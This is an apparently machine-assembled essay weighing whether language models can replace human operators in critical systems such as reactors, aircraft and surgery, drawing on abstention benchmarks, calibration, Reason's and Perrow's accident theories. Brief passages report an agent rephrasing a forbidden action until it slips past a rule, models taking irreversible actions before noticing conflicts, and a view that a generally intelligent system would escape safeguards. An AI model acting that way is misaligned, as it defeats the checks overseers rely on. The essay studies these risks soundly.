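# Can language models be trusted in critical systems as human operators are? General intelligence, skill thresholds and unpredictable failure

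## The argument and the terms it uses

People fly aircraft, run nuclear reactors and perform surgery, although nobody can list every way they might go wrong. They do this work in critical systems, whose failure can kill people or cause other grave and irreversible harm. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can now operate software and equipment, already do many other kinds of skilled work. Whether they can take over in critical systems depends partly on what makes people trustworthy there. One answer is that a person's general intelligence gives warning when a bad mistake is close, and that language models lack this ability or have too little of it.

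If a gauge shows coolant flowing backwards through a pump that seems to be running normally, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactor operators, expects the operator to stop. Under the NRC's 2014 guidance, *Safety Culture Common Language*, staff should investigate an odd reading before work continues, rather than simply blame the instrument. The licensed operators on shift may put the plant in a safe condition if they are uncertain about its state. According to the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, staff should also compare the alarm with redundant instruments, tell the supervisor, and halt any job that a worker does not understand. Operators do not always meet these expectations. The same manual reports that human error was behind three of every four significant events in commercial nuclear power between 1995 and 1999.

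A language model's response to the same reading is harder to predict. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) describes tests in which models sided with a user against a sensor that was always right. When the sensor data came as numbers, it had almost no influence on the answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents, which act through software tools, on pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline the other. The models did worst when the evidence conflicted. In one such task, a file's metadata and an official registry disagreed about which year's draft had been approved. On average, the models got both tasks right in only 28% of these pairs.

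Other tests went better. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged negative flow rates and impossible temperature patterns. Software had first turned the raw sensor values into sentences, which may have helped, since models have had trouble with bare numbers. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) had a model supervise a simulated chemical plant. The model kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39 test runs, while the plant's basic automatic controls failed in 15. However, Alhazmi didn't test the model with faulty sensors or compare it with human operators.

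### The five premises

The contrast between operator and model is one step in a longer argument. No single author states all of it, but it runs like this:

1. Neither people nor language models have a complete list of failure modes. (A failure mode is a particular way in which a component, person or model can go wrong.)
2. People can often tell when a serious error is near, and they then slow down, stop or ask.
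3. They can do so in situations nobody planned for, because they have general intelligence.
4. Language models do this worse than people, or not well enough.
5. So a language model should not replace a person in safety-critical work, verification included, until it passes some threshold.

Premise 1 is empirical, and few engineers would dispute it. The NRC wants reactor staff to understand that complex technologies "can fail in unpredictable ways". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, add that engineers cannot yet see in detail how a learned model works, so they have to test it from outside, which yields very low confidence. But nobody can see in detail how a pilot's mind works either. The premise applies equally to people and models, so it cannot count against models on its own.

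Ivan Vendrov stated something close to premises 2 and 3 in a comment on alyssavance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), a LessWrong forum post. Vendrov argued that people avoid catastrophe because they respond cautiously to novel situations. For example, a driver who sees something baffling ahead slows down. Whether people do this, and how often, is an empirical question. The "because" in premise 3 is trickier. General intelligence here means the ability to understand and act well in situations for which one was not specifically trained, so using it to explain why people cope with unplanned situations is close to circular. The premise has to predict something further to explain anything, for instance that people who handle unfamiliar problems well are also better at sensing their own mistakes.

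US regulators seem to count on operators sometimes being able to act well in situations the rules don't adequately cover. They allow a senior reactor operator to depart from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency to protect the public, if no permitted action is obviously good enough.

Premise 4 is also empirical, and it goes out of date quickly. It combines the claim that models judge their own limits worse than people do with the claim that they judge them too poorly for the task at hand. A model might be worse at this than a pilot but still good enough to sort maintenance records, or it could be better than a tired surgeon and still be unfit to operate. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make the comparative claim in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, published on Schneier on Security in January 2025. They observe that someone who makes mistakes in calculus will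 probably also answer "I don't know" to calculus questions, whereas a model makes errors across many subjects and states them as confidently as its correct answers. Developers have released several generations of models since then, and even the newest ones that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

Premise 5 is a judgement about what people ought to do, and it follows from the other four only with a view of how much risk is tolerable. The essay on Schneier on Security reaches a similar conclusion by analogy, arguing that organisations tend to keep people who make bizarre, inconsistent mistakes out of decision-making positions and should restrict AI systems in the same way. However, human performance need not be the standard. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are a hundred times less tolerable than deaths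 caused by human drivers. Premise 5 also assumes that nothing around the model will catch its errors, but engineers often add a guard, which is a simple, well-understood component that checks a less trustworthy one.

### Errors, thresholds and safeguards

A serious error is a mistake whose harm no later correction can undo. Driving off a cliff is a serious error, but drifting towards the next lane is not if the driver can still steer back. Seven of the models that Liu and colleagues tested made a small-scale version of this error when they cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

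A skill threshold is the level of competence, including competence at judging one's own limits, above which an operator may be trusted with a given task. To keep a licence, for example, a reactor operator must pass an examination every year and work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under instruction before working alone again. It is harder to demonstrate that a model has passed an equivalent threshold.

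A system that performs well in familiar conditions may not do so in unfamiliar ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which something was trained or tested and those in which it is used. It affects old-fashioned machinery as well as AI. The basic controls in Alhazmi's simulated plant worked well in the conditions engineers had tuned them for, but did not prevent an emergency shutdown when a disturbance pushed the plant far enough outside those conditions.

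Verification, the term used in premise 5, checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification meets the real need. Software can therefore pass verification even if its specification is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby point to the fatal crashes of Boeing 737s with the MCAS flight-control software, whose requirements did not deal with the failure of a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. They trace all modern aircraft failures to mistakes in validation and none to verification. So a model that checked code against a specification would take over the part of the job with the better record, and validation, which calls for imagination, would still have to be done.

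Several supposedly independent safeguards can also fail from one cause, as when a flood disables both backup generators in a basement. This is called a common-cause failure. Two copies of one language model that check each other's work are clearly vulnerable to it, since they share the same blind spots. Using different designs helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume that different designs fail independently.

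### Confidence that carries information

Self-assessment is an operator's own estimate of the chance of failing at a task, made before, during or after it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two qualities of self-assessment, calibration and discrimination, and an operator can be good at one while useless at the other. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures.

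Suppose two operators each predict whether ten tasks will go well. Eight go well and two fail. Operator A states 80% confidence for every task. Operator B states 90% for the eight that go well and 40% for the two that fail.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the eight successes | 80% | 90% |
| Confidence in the two failures | 80% | 40% |
| Average gap between confidence and success rate | 0 points | 16 points |
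| Success–failure pairs in which the success got higher confidence | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Combined score (1 is perfect) | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Operator A is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use A's predictions to decide which task to stop. B is underconfident about the successes and overconfident about the failures, yet a supervisor who halted every task B rated below 50% would have caught both failures and interrupted nothing else. The combined score is one minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. It rewards both calibration and the ability to tell failures from successes, and B scores higher. Calibration is the less valuable of the two for critical work, because knowing that 2% of operations go wrong does not tell a surgeon which patient is in danger.

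### When to stop

Abstention means declining to act, or handing the task to someone else, when the risk of error is too high. How high is too high depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that an action leads to a serious error, L the cost of that error and C the cost of stopping. Acting costs p × L on average and stopping costs C, so the operator should act only if

p × L < C, which is the same as p < C / L.

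Suppose a shutdown costs $1 million and the accident it might prevent would cost $10 billion. L is then 10,000 times C, and the operator should carry on only while the chance of the accident is below 1 in 10,000. This standard is demanding because operators facing risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 would both say they were more than 99% sure that all was well, but only the second should continue.

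Such moments are also rare. Using the US road death rate of about one per 100 million miles and a guess of 100 decisions per mile, alyssavance estimated that drivers make roughly one fatal decision in 10 billion. The estimate is very rough, and another commenter objected that drivers can easily correct most of those decisions. If it is close to right, a moment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is a million times more dangerous than an ordinary one, and the driver's skill lies in noticing it.

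Often nobody can quantify p. In such cases, the NRC places the burden of proof on going ahead, so staff must find an action "safe to proceed, rather than unsafe in order to stop". This rule works where stopping is fairly safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and Alhazmi notes that process-safety incidents at chemical plants concentrate in start-up and shutdown. C therefore includes some danger from stopping itself.

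An operator who always stops is no use either. In Liu and colleagues' paired tasks, an agent that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. An agent that followed the rule would also stop more readily as L rose, but there was little sign of this. The models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that were only requests for information. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models that plan robots' movements, the most common failure was to pick one plausible object when an instruction was ambiguous instead of asking which was meant. Needless action does not always matter, though. Across the four model set-ups in Alhazmi's plant, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no action, and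 only one of those interventions led to a trip.

### Two rival explanations

One rival view is that the safety of critical work depends less on operators than on the equipment, procedures and cross-checks around them, which people have spent decades adapting to human mistakes. The other is that the operator matters, but safe operation is a skill, and a model could be skilled enough without having a mind like a person's.

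These views differ on four questions. The first is whether people can tell when they are about to make a serious error. If they mostly cannot, the second premise of the argument from general intelligence fails, and the safety of reactors and airlines must come from something other than that ability. The second is whether language models can tell when they are about to fail. The skill view expects them to get better at this as they get better at the work, so Liu and colleagues' finding that abstention is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks is a problem for that view. The third is whether other people can anticipate where a model will fail. If they can, engineers could build safeguards around a model that cannot anticipate its own failures, much as they have for forgetful humans. The fourth is which safety-critical verification can be handed to a model. The answer may depend on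 whether an independent check would catch a wrong result, or whether the job is to notice a danger that nobody thought to write down.

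## The case that general intelligence makes human operators safe

A driving test takes less than an hour, but whoever passes it may then drive in snow, past accidents and through cities the examiner never saw. In 2016 Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, explained that this is less reckless than it sounds because the test is only half of what a licence requires. The other half is being 16, which stands in for maturity. In the United States a 12-year-old who drives very well still can't get a licence, and Koopman knew of no state that would let one practise on public roads, even with an adult in the car. By maturity he meant the ability to recognise that something isn't right, bring the car to a safe state, improvise when something weird happens, and make allowances for other drivers who are having a bad day.

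The examiner tests almost none of this and mostly doesn't need to, because applicants have acquired it over sixteen years of life. Developers can't assume the same of a machine. Koopman therefore wanted separate evidence of maturity before a machine took the skills test, and suggested that a rigorous engineering process could provide it. He had the same concern seven years later, when he told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that self-driving software handles what its developers have taught it well but handles the unexpected badly.

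Assuming maturity greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose a regulator knew only a machine's driving record and wanted to be 95% confident that it was no deadlier than the average US driver, at about one death per 100 million miles. A machine with exactly that death rate would have a probability of e^(−n / 100 million) of driving n miles without a death, which falls to 5% when n reaches about 300 million. The machine would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a death, while the teenager has to drive only a few miles and prove their age. On the general-intelligence view, this gap exists because one general ability underlies everything a person does, so a small sample of their behavior is informative about the rest.

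### How rare fatal errors are

The estimate by alyssavance that drivers make one fatal decision in 10 billion belongs to a larger comparison. Developers usually judge machine-learning systems by their average performance, whereas a critical system needs good performance in the worst case, and people seem to be astonishingly good there. The same arithmetic works for other jobs:

| Activity | Record | Guessed chances to make a fatal error | Implied rate |
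|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 death per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| Commercial flying | a handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights | 100 per flight | about 1 in 1 billion |
| Cosmetic surgery | 1 death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million |

These results depend heavily on the guesses in the third column. With ten decisions per mile instead of 100, the driver's figure becomes one in a billion. The text generator in the comparison behaved acceptably 99.997% of the time, failing about once in 33,000 attempts. That figure dates from 2022 and is of little use for judging current models. It also includes every bad output, while the human figures include only deaths.

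Several people who replied to the post raised this mismatch. One objection was that drivers can correct most bad decisions. If only one decision in 1,000 leaves no chance to correct a mistake, drivers get one in 10 million of those wrong, which is still impressive but a thousand times less so. Another commenter recalled reading that pilots make an error roughly every six minutes. If so, they make about 20 on a two-hour flight, and nearly all of them do no harm because somebody notices in time. The driving record also includes people who were drunk, tired or texting, so an alert driver does better than the average. But the alert driver may not be the right standard, because a machine that replaced every driver would also replace the impaired and distracted ones.

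In the reply that supplied the argument's second and third premises, Ivan Vendrov also conceded that people were probably already worse than deep-learning systems at recognising what is in a scene when they have less than a second to look. He thought people's advantage was caution, and illustrated its effect with a standard test of reading handwritten digits, on which good systems score around 99.9%. He guessed that a system that answered "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of digits might get the rest right at least 99.9999% of the time, without becoming any better at recognising digits.

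This argument now depends more on self-knowledge than on accuracy, which slightly helps those who think a machine could be safe without general intelligence. A machine could be cautious too, if it can tell which cases confuse it. One reader doubted that anybody knew how to get a useful "I don't know" out of a neural network on tasks harder than recognizing digits.

### What happens in the operator's head

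On this view, a human operator handles unexpected events in roughly four steps. The operator keeps a working model of the situation, notices when events stop fitting it, imagines how possible actions would turn out, and picks one that leaves room to change course if the revised model is also wrong.

The first and third steps come from *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) by Jens Rasmussen, a researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. The paper sorts the behaviour of people operating machinery into three levels. At the skill level they act smoothly and automatically, as a cyclist does, and can't say how they do it. At the rule level they recognise a familiar situation and follow a stored procedure. At the knowledge level no stored procedure fits, so they have to state their goal explicitly, think of several plans, and test each one, usually against a mental model of how the system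 works rather than on the system itself.

An operator can use the same gauge at all three levels. It can be a signal for holding a flow steady by hand, or a sign that it is time to start procedure 12. Only an operator who treats the reading as a symbol, a fact about the physical state of the water, can use it to predict how the plant will respond to a disturbance nobody has met before. On this account, general intelligence is the capacity to work at the knowledge level in any field, together with some sense of when to do so.

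People find that last part hard. Rasmussen quotes the operators on duty at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania reactor that partly melted down in 1979. One of them, Frederick, told Congress that he took a high gauge reading to mean the system had too much water. The reactor was in fact losing water through a stuck valve. He was interpreting the gauge using the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had foreseen. The crew was still working at the rule level. Frederick's colleague Faust described them trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

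Two flights from 2009 show that general intelligence can help in an emergency but is not always enough. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, credits the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 with a quick mental simulation of whether the aircraft could reach a nearby airport without engine power. He chose the Hudson River instead. Automation helped by trimming the aircraft and holding the best glide speed, which pilots find difficult. On Air France Flight 447, ice in the speed sensors gave the crew false readings. They could not cope with the uncertainty, and the aircraft crashed. Both crews had general intelligence, and Cummings attributes the difference to knowledge and expertise. Cummings holds that pilots gain expertise more by dealing with many failures than by flying thousands of trouble-free hours.

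### Noticing that the picture is wrong

Rasmussen's levels describe what people do once they know that a situation is unfamiliar. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how people notice that it is. The paper treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't settle. Calculation can fail because nobody can list the possible outcomes or because the situation lies far outside anyone's experience, and both can be true in a reactor emergency.

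They divide the strategies into two kinds. Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself and include rules of thumb and cause-and-effect stories. Metacognitive strategies, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, manage the object-level ones. People use them to check whether they have the facts they need, to choose between strategies that lead to conflicting conclusions, and to watch the results for signs that a strategy has produced nonsense. Watching for such signs would have helped at Three Mile Island.

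Johnson and colleagues describe Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior doctor because the junior knows the patient's history better. She has to recognise a gap in her knowledge, know who can fill it, and defer to them. Another character, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has already lost and asks what caused the defeat. A good safety engineer does something close to this before an accident, and this part of the argument bears most directly on foreseeing failure modes.

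Johnson and colleagues think AI is weak at metacognition, though they grant that models can do some metacognitive tasks, such as sorting mathematics problems by the method that would solve them. Models often invent an answer rather than admit ignorance, and they misjudge their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. The paper reviews other people's results from 2025 and earlier and reports no new experiments, so it is better evidence for how the mechanism might work than for how current models perform.

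It also supports the strong version of the argument less than one might expect, because on its account an operator needs metacognition but need not be human. Johnson and colleagues think developers could repair the weakness with better-calibrated confidence, models of the system's own abilities, and constant monitoring of its performance. They do not insist that the result would resemble a human mind. Many human shortcuts exist because mental effort is scarce, and a machine with computing power to spare might sensibly think much harder about a decision than any person would.

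### Where machines fall short

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs an autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, has applied Rasmussen's levels to machines for over a decade. In 2014 she added expertise as a fourth level and ordered all four by how much uncertainty each can handle. She concluded that skill-based tasks with reliable sensors were the best candidates for automation and that rule-based tasks were possible candidates. She also concluded that computers could help organise information at the knowledge level, but that human reasoning was superior at the level of expertise.

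In a later paper, *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) explained the limit by distinguishing bottom-up from top-down reasoning. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture from sensory input, and top-down reasoning uses expectations to fill the gaps. When snow hides part of a lane marking or a branch hides part of a stop sign, a driver sees the visible part and infers the rest. Machine learning, she argued, did only the bottom-up reasoning. Engineers usually respond by collecting more pictures of snowy lanes and overgrown signs. Cummings likened this to putting a finger in a dyke, because every new sensor and every new condition requires more pictures.

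Her best-known case is weaker than it looks. A lorry driver backed up slowly to get more room, expecting the vehicle behind to back up too. That vehicle, a driverless shuttle, stayed put, and the two collided. A human driver would have understood what the lorry driver wanted. But the shuttle could not reverse, so the collision was partly due to its designers' choices rather than its lack of top-down reasoning.

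Cummings's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023) describes a June 2022 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi began a feasible left turn between two cars, then braked to a halt in the middle of the intersection. Its software had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. The car drove straight on and hit the robotaxi. Stopping is usually the cautious action, but here it was about the worst one available. A rule of stopping when unsure therefore can't replace the fourth step of the mechanism, because knowing which action is cautious requires an accurate picture of the scene.

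Cummings extends the argument from cars to language models, saying that both make statistical guesses from training data and neither can judge whether a guess is good enough for the occasion. She held to this view in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), where she called putting language models in charge of weapons the worst idea there has ever been and answered "no" five times to the suggestion of using them inside nuclear reactors. She said a model may give different answers to the same question, and that this unpredictability comes with its creativity. Unpredictability alone doesn't distinguish models from people, who also answer differently on different days. It matters if neither people nor the model itself can identify the bad answer.

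### Skills that don't come together

AI systems no longer fit Cummings's scheme well, which suggests that machines should master the easy levels first and stall at the hard ones. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and one of Johnson's co-authors, observes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still occasionally fail at problems for schoolchildren. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, for instance that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average, which doesn't change the total. Several models then did dramatically worse. Newer models may well ignore such details, but Mitchell's larger claim is that unhumanlike failures have persisted as the systems have improved.

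Her explanation of why this matters extends Koopman's point well beyond driving. Skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. Tests written for people depend on this unstated pattern. The bar exam, for example, is designed for candidates who haven't memorised a large part of the internet. A model may score just as high on it, but we can't infer from that score how the model will do at anything that wasn't tested.

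Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, blames the same thing. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who does very well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, only more so. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and "would not make mistakes that our AIs make".

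A 15-year-old is an odd example here, because 15 is too young for a driving licence under the scheme Koopman described. A bright 12-year-old learns unfamiliar things well and is also too young. If society bars such people from driving, it must think that safe operation takes more than the ability to generalise.

Sutskever suggests what that might be. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man remained articulate and did fine on tests and puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever connects this with what machine-learning researchers call a value function, an estimate made partway through a task of how well it is going. For example, a chess player who has just lost a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. According to the second premise, operators have something very close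 to this, an early feeling that things are going badly. The man seems to have lost that feeling but kept the intelligence that tests measure. One half-remembered case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the warning doesn't come from general intelligence. Sutskever also expects that machines can learn value functions, so he isn't describing a permanent human advantage.

### All or nothing

If general intelligence is what qualifies an operator, it matters whether it comes in degrees. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that it doesn't. He compares it to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer with enough time and memory carry out any computation. A machine either has this property or lacks it, and one that narrowly misses it is fundamentally weaker. Ruthenis thinks minds are similar. People can build a mental model of any system, including ones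 their ancestors never met, and use it to plan. A language model, as Ruthenis saw it in 2023, instead draws on a huge stock of ready-made routines and fills in the blanks. It can handle an equation with a nonsense word for a variable because it already has a slot for variables. The stock is so large that outsiders struggle to find a problem it doesn't cover.

Critics replied that ordinary computers became Turing-complete decades ago without becoming intelligent, and that it would be strange to score GPT-4 at zero for general intelligence. One suggested a compromise based on the sum a + ar + ar² + …, which equals a / (1 − r). This is 2a when r is 0.5, 10a when r is 0.9, and grows without limit as r approaches 1. Steady progress in r would then look from outside like very little progress followed by a leap. Cummings is among those who see degrees rather than a threshold, since she places her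 four levels on a continuum with no clear thresholds.

The fifth premise, that a model should pass some threshold before it replaces a person, leads to different rules under the two positions. If general intelligence comes in degrees, the threshold can vary with the job, perhaps low for sorting maintenance records and very high for running a reactor, and a regulator could approach it gradually, collecting evidence on the way. If general intelligence is all or nothing, the same threshold applies to every job in which the unforeseen can happen. Higher test scores would not be enough to pass it, because they might reflect only a larger stock of routines. A model that did pass would no longer face this objection in any of those jobs.

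Ruthenis would not put a system in control even if it crossed the threshold of general intelligence. He expects such a system to escape safeguards designed for systems below the threshold. He also thinks that nobody can reliably distinguish a weak general intelligence from a very good collection of routines by behaviour alone. A regulator who accepts the all-or-nothing view would therefore have no reliable way to tell from a system's behaviour whether it has crossed the threshold.

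His evidence is also dated. He cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs by language models in support of his theory, but Mitchell now lists long-standing problems in mathematics and biology that AI has helped people solve. Ruthenis could answer that models have crossed the threshold, or that breakthroughs never required crossing it. Because his theory is compatible with either answer, it isn't much use for licensing.

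### Whether the term explains anything

To escape the charge of circularity, the third premise must predict something that a researcher could check without counting accidents.

One such prediction follows from Mitchell's observation. If a single general ability underlies an operator's skills, then among trainees who do equally well in routine drills, scores on unfamiliar puzzles should help predict who will handle a simulator fault they weren't taught to handle. Puzzle scores should be much less useful for predicting how language models handle such faults. If the scores didn't improve predictions for human trainees beyond what drill results already provide, the third premise would be seriously in doubt.

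The view also implies that people's ability to solve problems is linked to their ability to sense their own mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that the two abilities are largely not linked in models. A defender can say that this is what a lack of general intelligence looks like, but that defence works only if the abilities are linked in people, which depends on evidence about human self-assessment. If they aren't linked in people either, the finding doesn't show a defect specific to models.

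A third prediction is that an intelligent operator should stay fairly safe when the equipment and procedures change. Several replies to alyssavance give reasons to doubt this. According to one, the tasks people do very reliably are a selected set, because tasks they kept failing would have disappeared or taken a more forgiving form. In another, a commenter noted that surgery used to be far deadlier. Surgeons a few generations ago were presumably as intelligent as today's, but surgical tools, methods and training have changed since then. In a third, a commenter recalled tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more often, because it was easier to give an extreme input by accident.

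One commenter answered that none of this affects the practical decision. If people are reliable only within a framework of knowledge and trained procedures, and AI systems can't use that framework, then people are still more reliable and should keep the job. This defends the conclusion but gives up the third premise, since the framework now explains much of the reliability that general intelligence was supposed to explain.

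## The case that surrounding systems, not operators, make critical work safe

A commenter replying to alyssavance pointed out that surgery became safer without any change in surgeons' brains, partly because robots now do some parts of operations better than people can. According to the systems view, most critical work has a similar history, and operators look reliable because other people have rearranged the work so that ordinary mistakes do little harm.

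Another commenter recalled that human error led to quite a few catastrophes in the early years of spaceflight and nuclear power, and that people then changed the job so that such errors were less likely to matter. A third thought the engineers who design roads and cars deserve some credit, though they didn't know how much. If so, the estimate of one fatal decision in 10 billion reflects crash barriers and crumple zones as well as drivers.

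Safeguards designed around human mistakes may not protect against other kinds of mistakes. If an employer replaces a person with a language model and changes nothing else, the work could become more dangerous even if the model is a better operator than the person was.

### Checks that fit human mistakes

Many everyday precautions depend on knowing how people go wrong. The essay on Schneier on Security gives several examples. Casinos rotate their dealers because people who do one task for too long make mistakes. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that nobody operates on the wrong one, and they count the instruments to make sure none is left inside the patient. The psychologist James Reason notes in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, that people are especially likely to forget a step near the end of a task, once they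 have achieved its main goal. For example, a surgeon who has just repaired a heart may forget to take out the swabs.

Human mistakes also tend to cluster. People make more of them when they are tired or near the limits of their knowledge, and they often admit when they don't know something, so a supervisor can guess where to look. Suppose a trainee sorts 1,000 maintenance records and gets ten wrong, all among the 50 that concern an unfamiliar machine. Rechecking those 50 finds every mistake. If a model also gets ten wrong but its mistakes are spread at random, rechecking any 50 records finds half a mistake on average, and the supervisor would have to recheck all 1,000 to be sure of finding all ten.

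Schneier and Sanders believed in January 2025 that model mistakes were scattered in roughly this way, though how irregular they are has to be measured. They proposed training models to make more intelligible mistakes and inventing new checks for the unintelligible ones. One such check is to ask a model the same question many times in different words and combine the answers, a repetition no human expert would tolerate. It works only on mistakes that depend on the wording. Some model mistakes resemble human ones. People's answers to poll questions also change with the phrasing, and both people and models can lose track of the middle of a long document.

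Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, look for counterparts in AI agents to twelve standard causes of human error. The counterpart of fatigue is having to take in more information than the model can process, which suggests a familiar remedy, giving part of the work to another agent. The counterpart of complacency is relying on training data when newer information is available. A stranger problem is that an agent may rightly reject a forbidden action, then keep rephrasing it until one version gets past the rule. The paper reports no experiments, so it suggests what designers could check but gives no evidence that the remedies work.

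### Layers with holes in them

In *Human error* (2000), Reason contrasts two ways of explaining an accident. In the person approach, investigators look for whoever was careless or forgetful, and respond with blame, retraining or another procedure. In the system approach, they assume that people will make mistakes and try to find out why the defences failed. Reason compares those defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures each have holes, which open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes are mistakes by people on the spot. Others are what Reason calls latent conditions, such as understaffing or an untrustworthy alarm, which designers and managers may have created years earlier.

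One of his cases is the death of an 18-year-old at Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham in 2001. The patient had largely recovered from leukaemia when a junior doctor injected vincristine into his spine. The drug is meant to go into a vein, and usually causes irreversible nerve damage if injected into the spine. Hospital protocol required staff to pack spinal and intravenous drugs separately and give them on different days, but the patient often missed appointments, so someone trying to help put both in one package. The supervising doctor had been in post for three days and wasn't supposed to be doing clinical work yet, but he agreed to supervise because nobody else seemed to be available. He read out the patient's name, the drug and the dose from the syringe, but not where the injection should go.

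Reason says most of the conditions for the accident were in place 20 minutes before the injection. This supports his claim that the same circumstances lead different people to make similar mistakes, and replacing these two doctors with two equally inexperienced ones might not have helped. But the junior doctor did ask whether the vincristine was for the spine. The question looks like the warning that the general-intelligence view relies on, and the supervisor missed its significance.

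### Accidents whoever is in charge

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999) argues that adding layers of protection to make up for holes in the existing ones can make matters worse. His theory, developed after Three Mile Island, depends on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow holds that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, however good its operators are. Extra safeguards add to the complexity. Perrow's publisher points out that tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

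Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add the case of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson still think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considers is redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, or make connectors different shapes so that nobody can join the wrong ones. They can limit the damage from causes they haven't predicted, as a ship's designer does by providing lifeboats without listing every way the ship might sink.

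Dulac and colleagues use air traffic control as an example of loosening the coupling. Its designers divided the sky into sectors, tightly limited how one sector affects another, and required enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because it is neither complex nor tightly coupled, whereas other researchers had cited it as proof that a well-run organisation can safely operate a system that is both.

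Dulac and colleagues also object to how those researchers identified reliable organisations. The researchers asked how many times an organisation could have had a catastrophe and didn't. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe every second, so almost any organisation would count as reliable. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over the same operating time. The same objection applies to the estimates of how rarely drivers, pilots and surgeons make fatal errors.

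Perrow's argument counts against both human and artificial operators, but perhaps not equally. The tightness of coupling depends partly on how fast the operator can respond. A model that can read every gauge in a second effectively has more time to act than a crew that needs five minutes. Speed helps less with interactive complexity, because a faster operator who doesn't understand what is happening can do the wrong thing sooner. And if several models react to one another within seconds, the people supervising them face a more tightly coupled system than before.

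### What engineers want to know first

Engineers who build equipment that has to work the first time don't rely on layers alone. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who worked alongside such engineers for several years and now researches AI safety, describes their methods in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* These engineers know exactly what the equipment must do, such as report a certain quantity every few milliseconds within a set noise limit. They know what heat, vibration and other stresses it will face. They also understand it well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts.

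Then the engineers test it. Even if it passes, they compare the many measurements from the tests with their calculations, because any mismatch may reveal something the calculations left out. Some of Byrnes's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They had nowhere to try it in those conditions beforehand, but it worked. They were confident because they understood the device well enough to predict how it would behave somewhere new.

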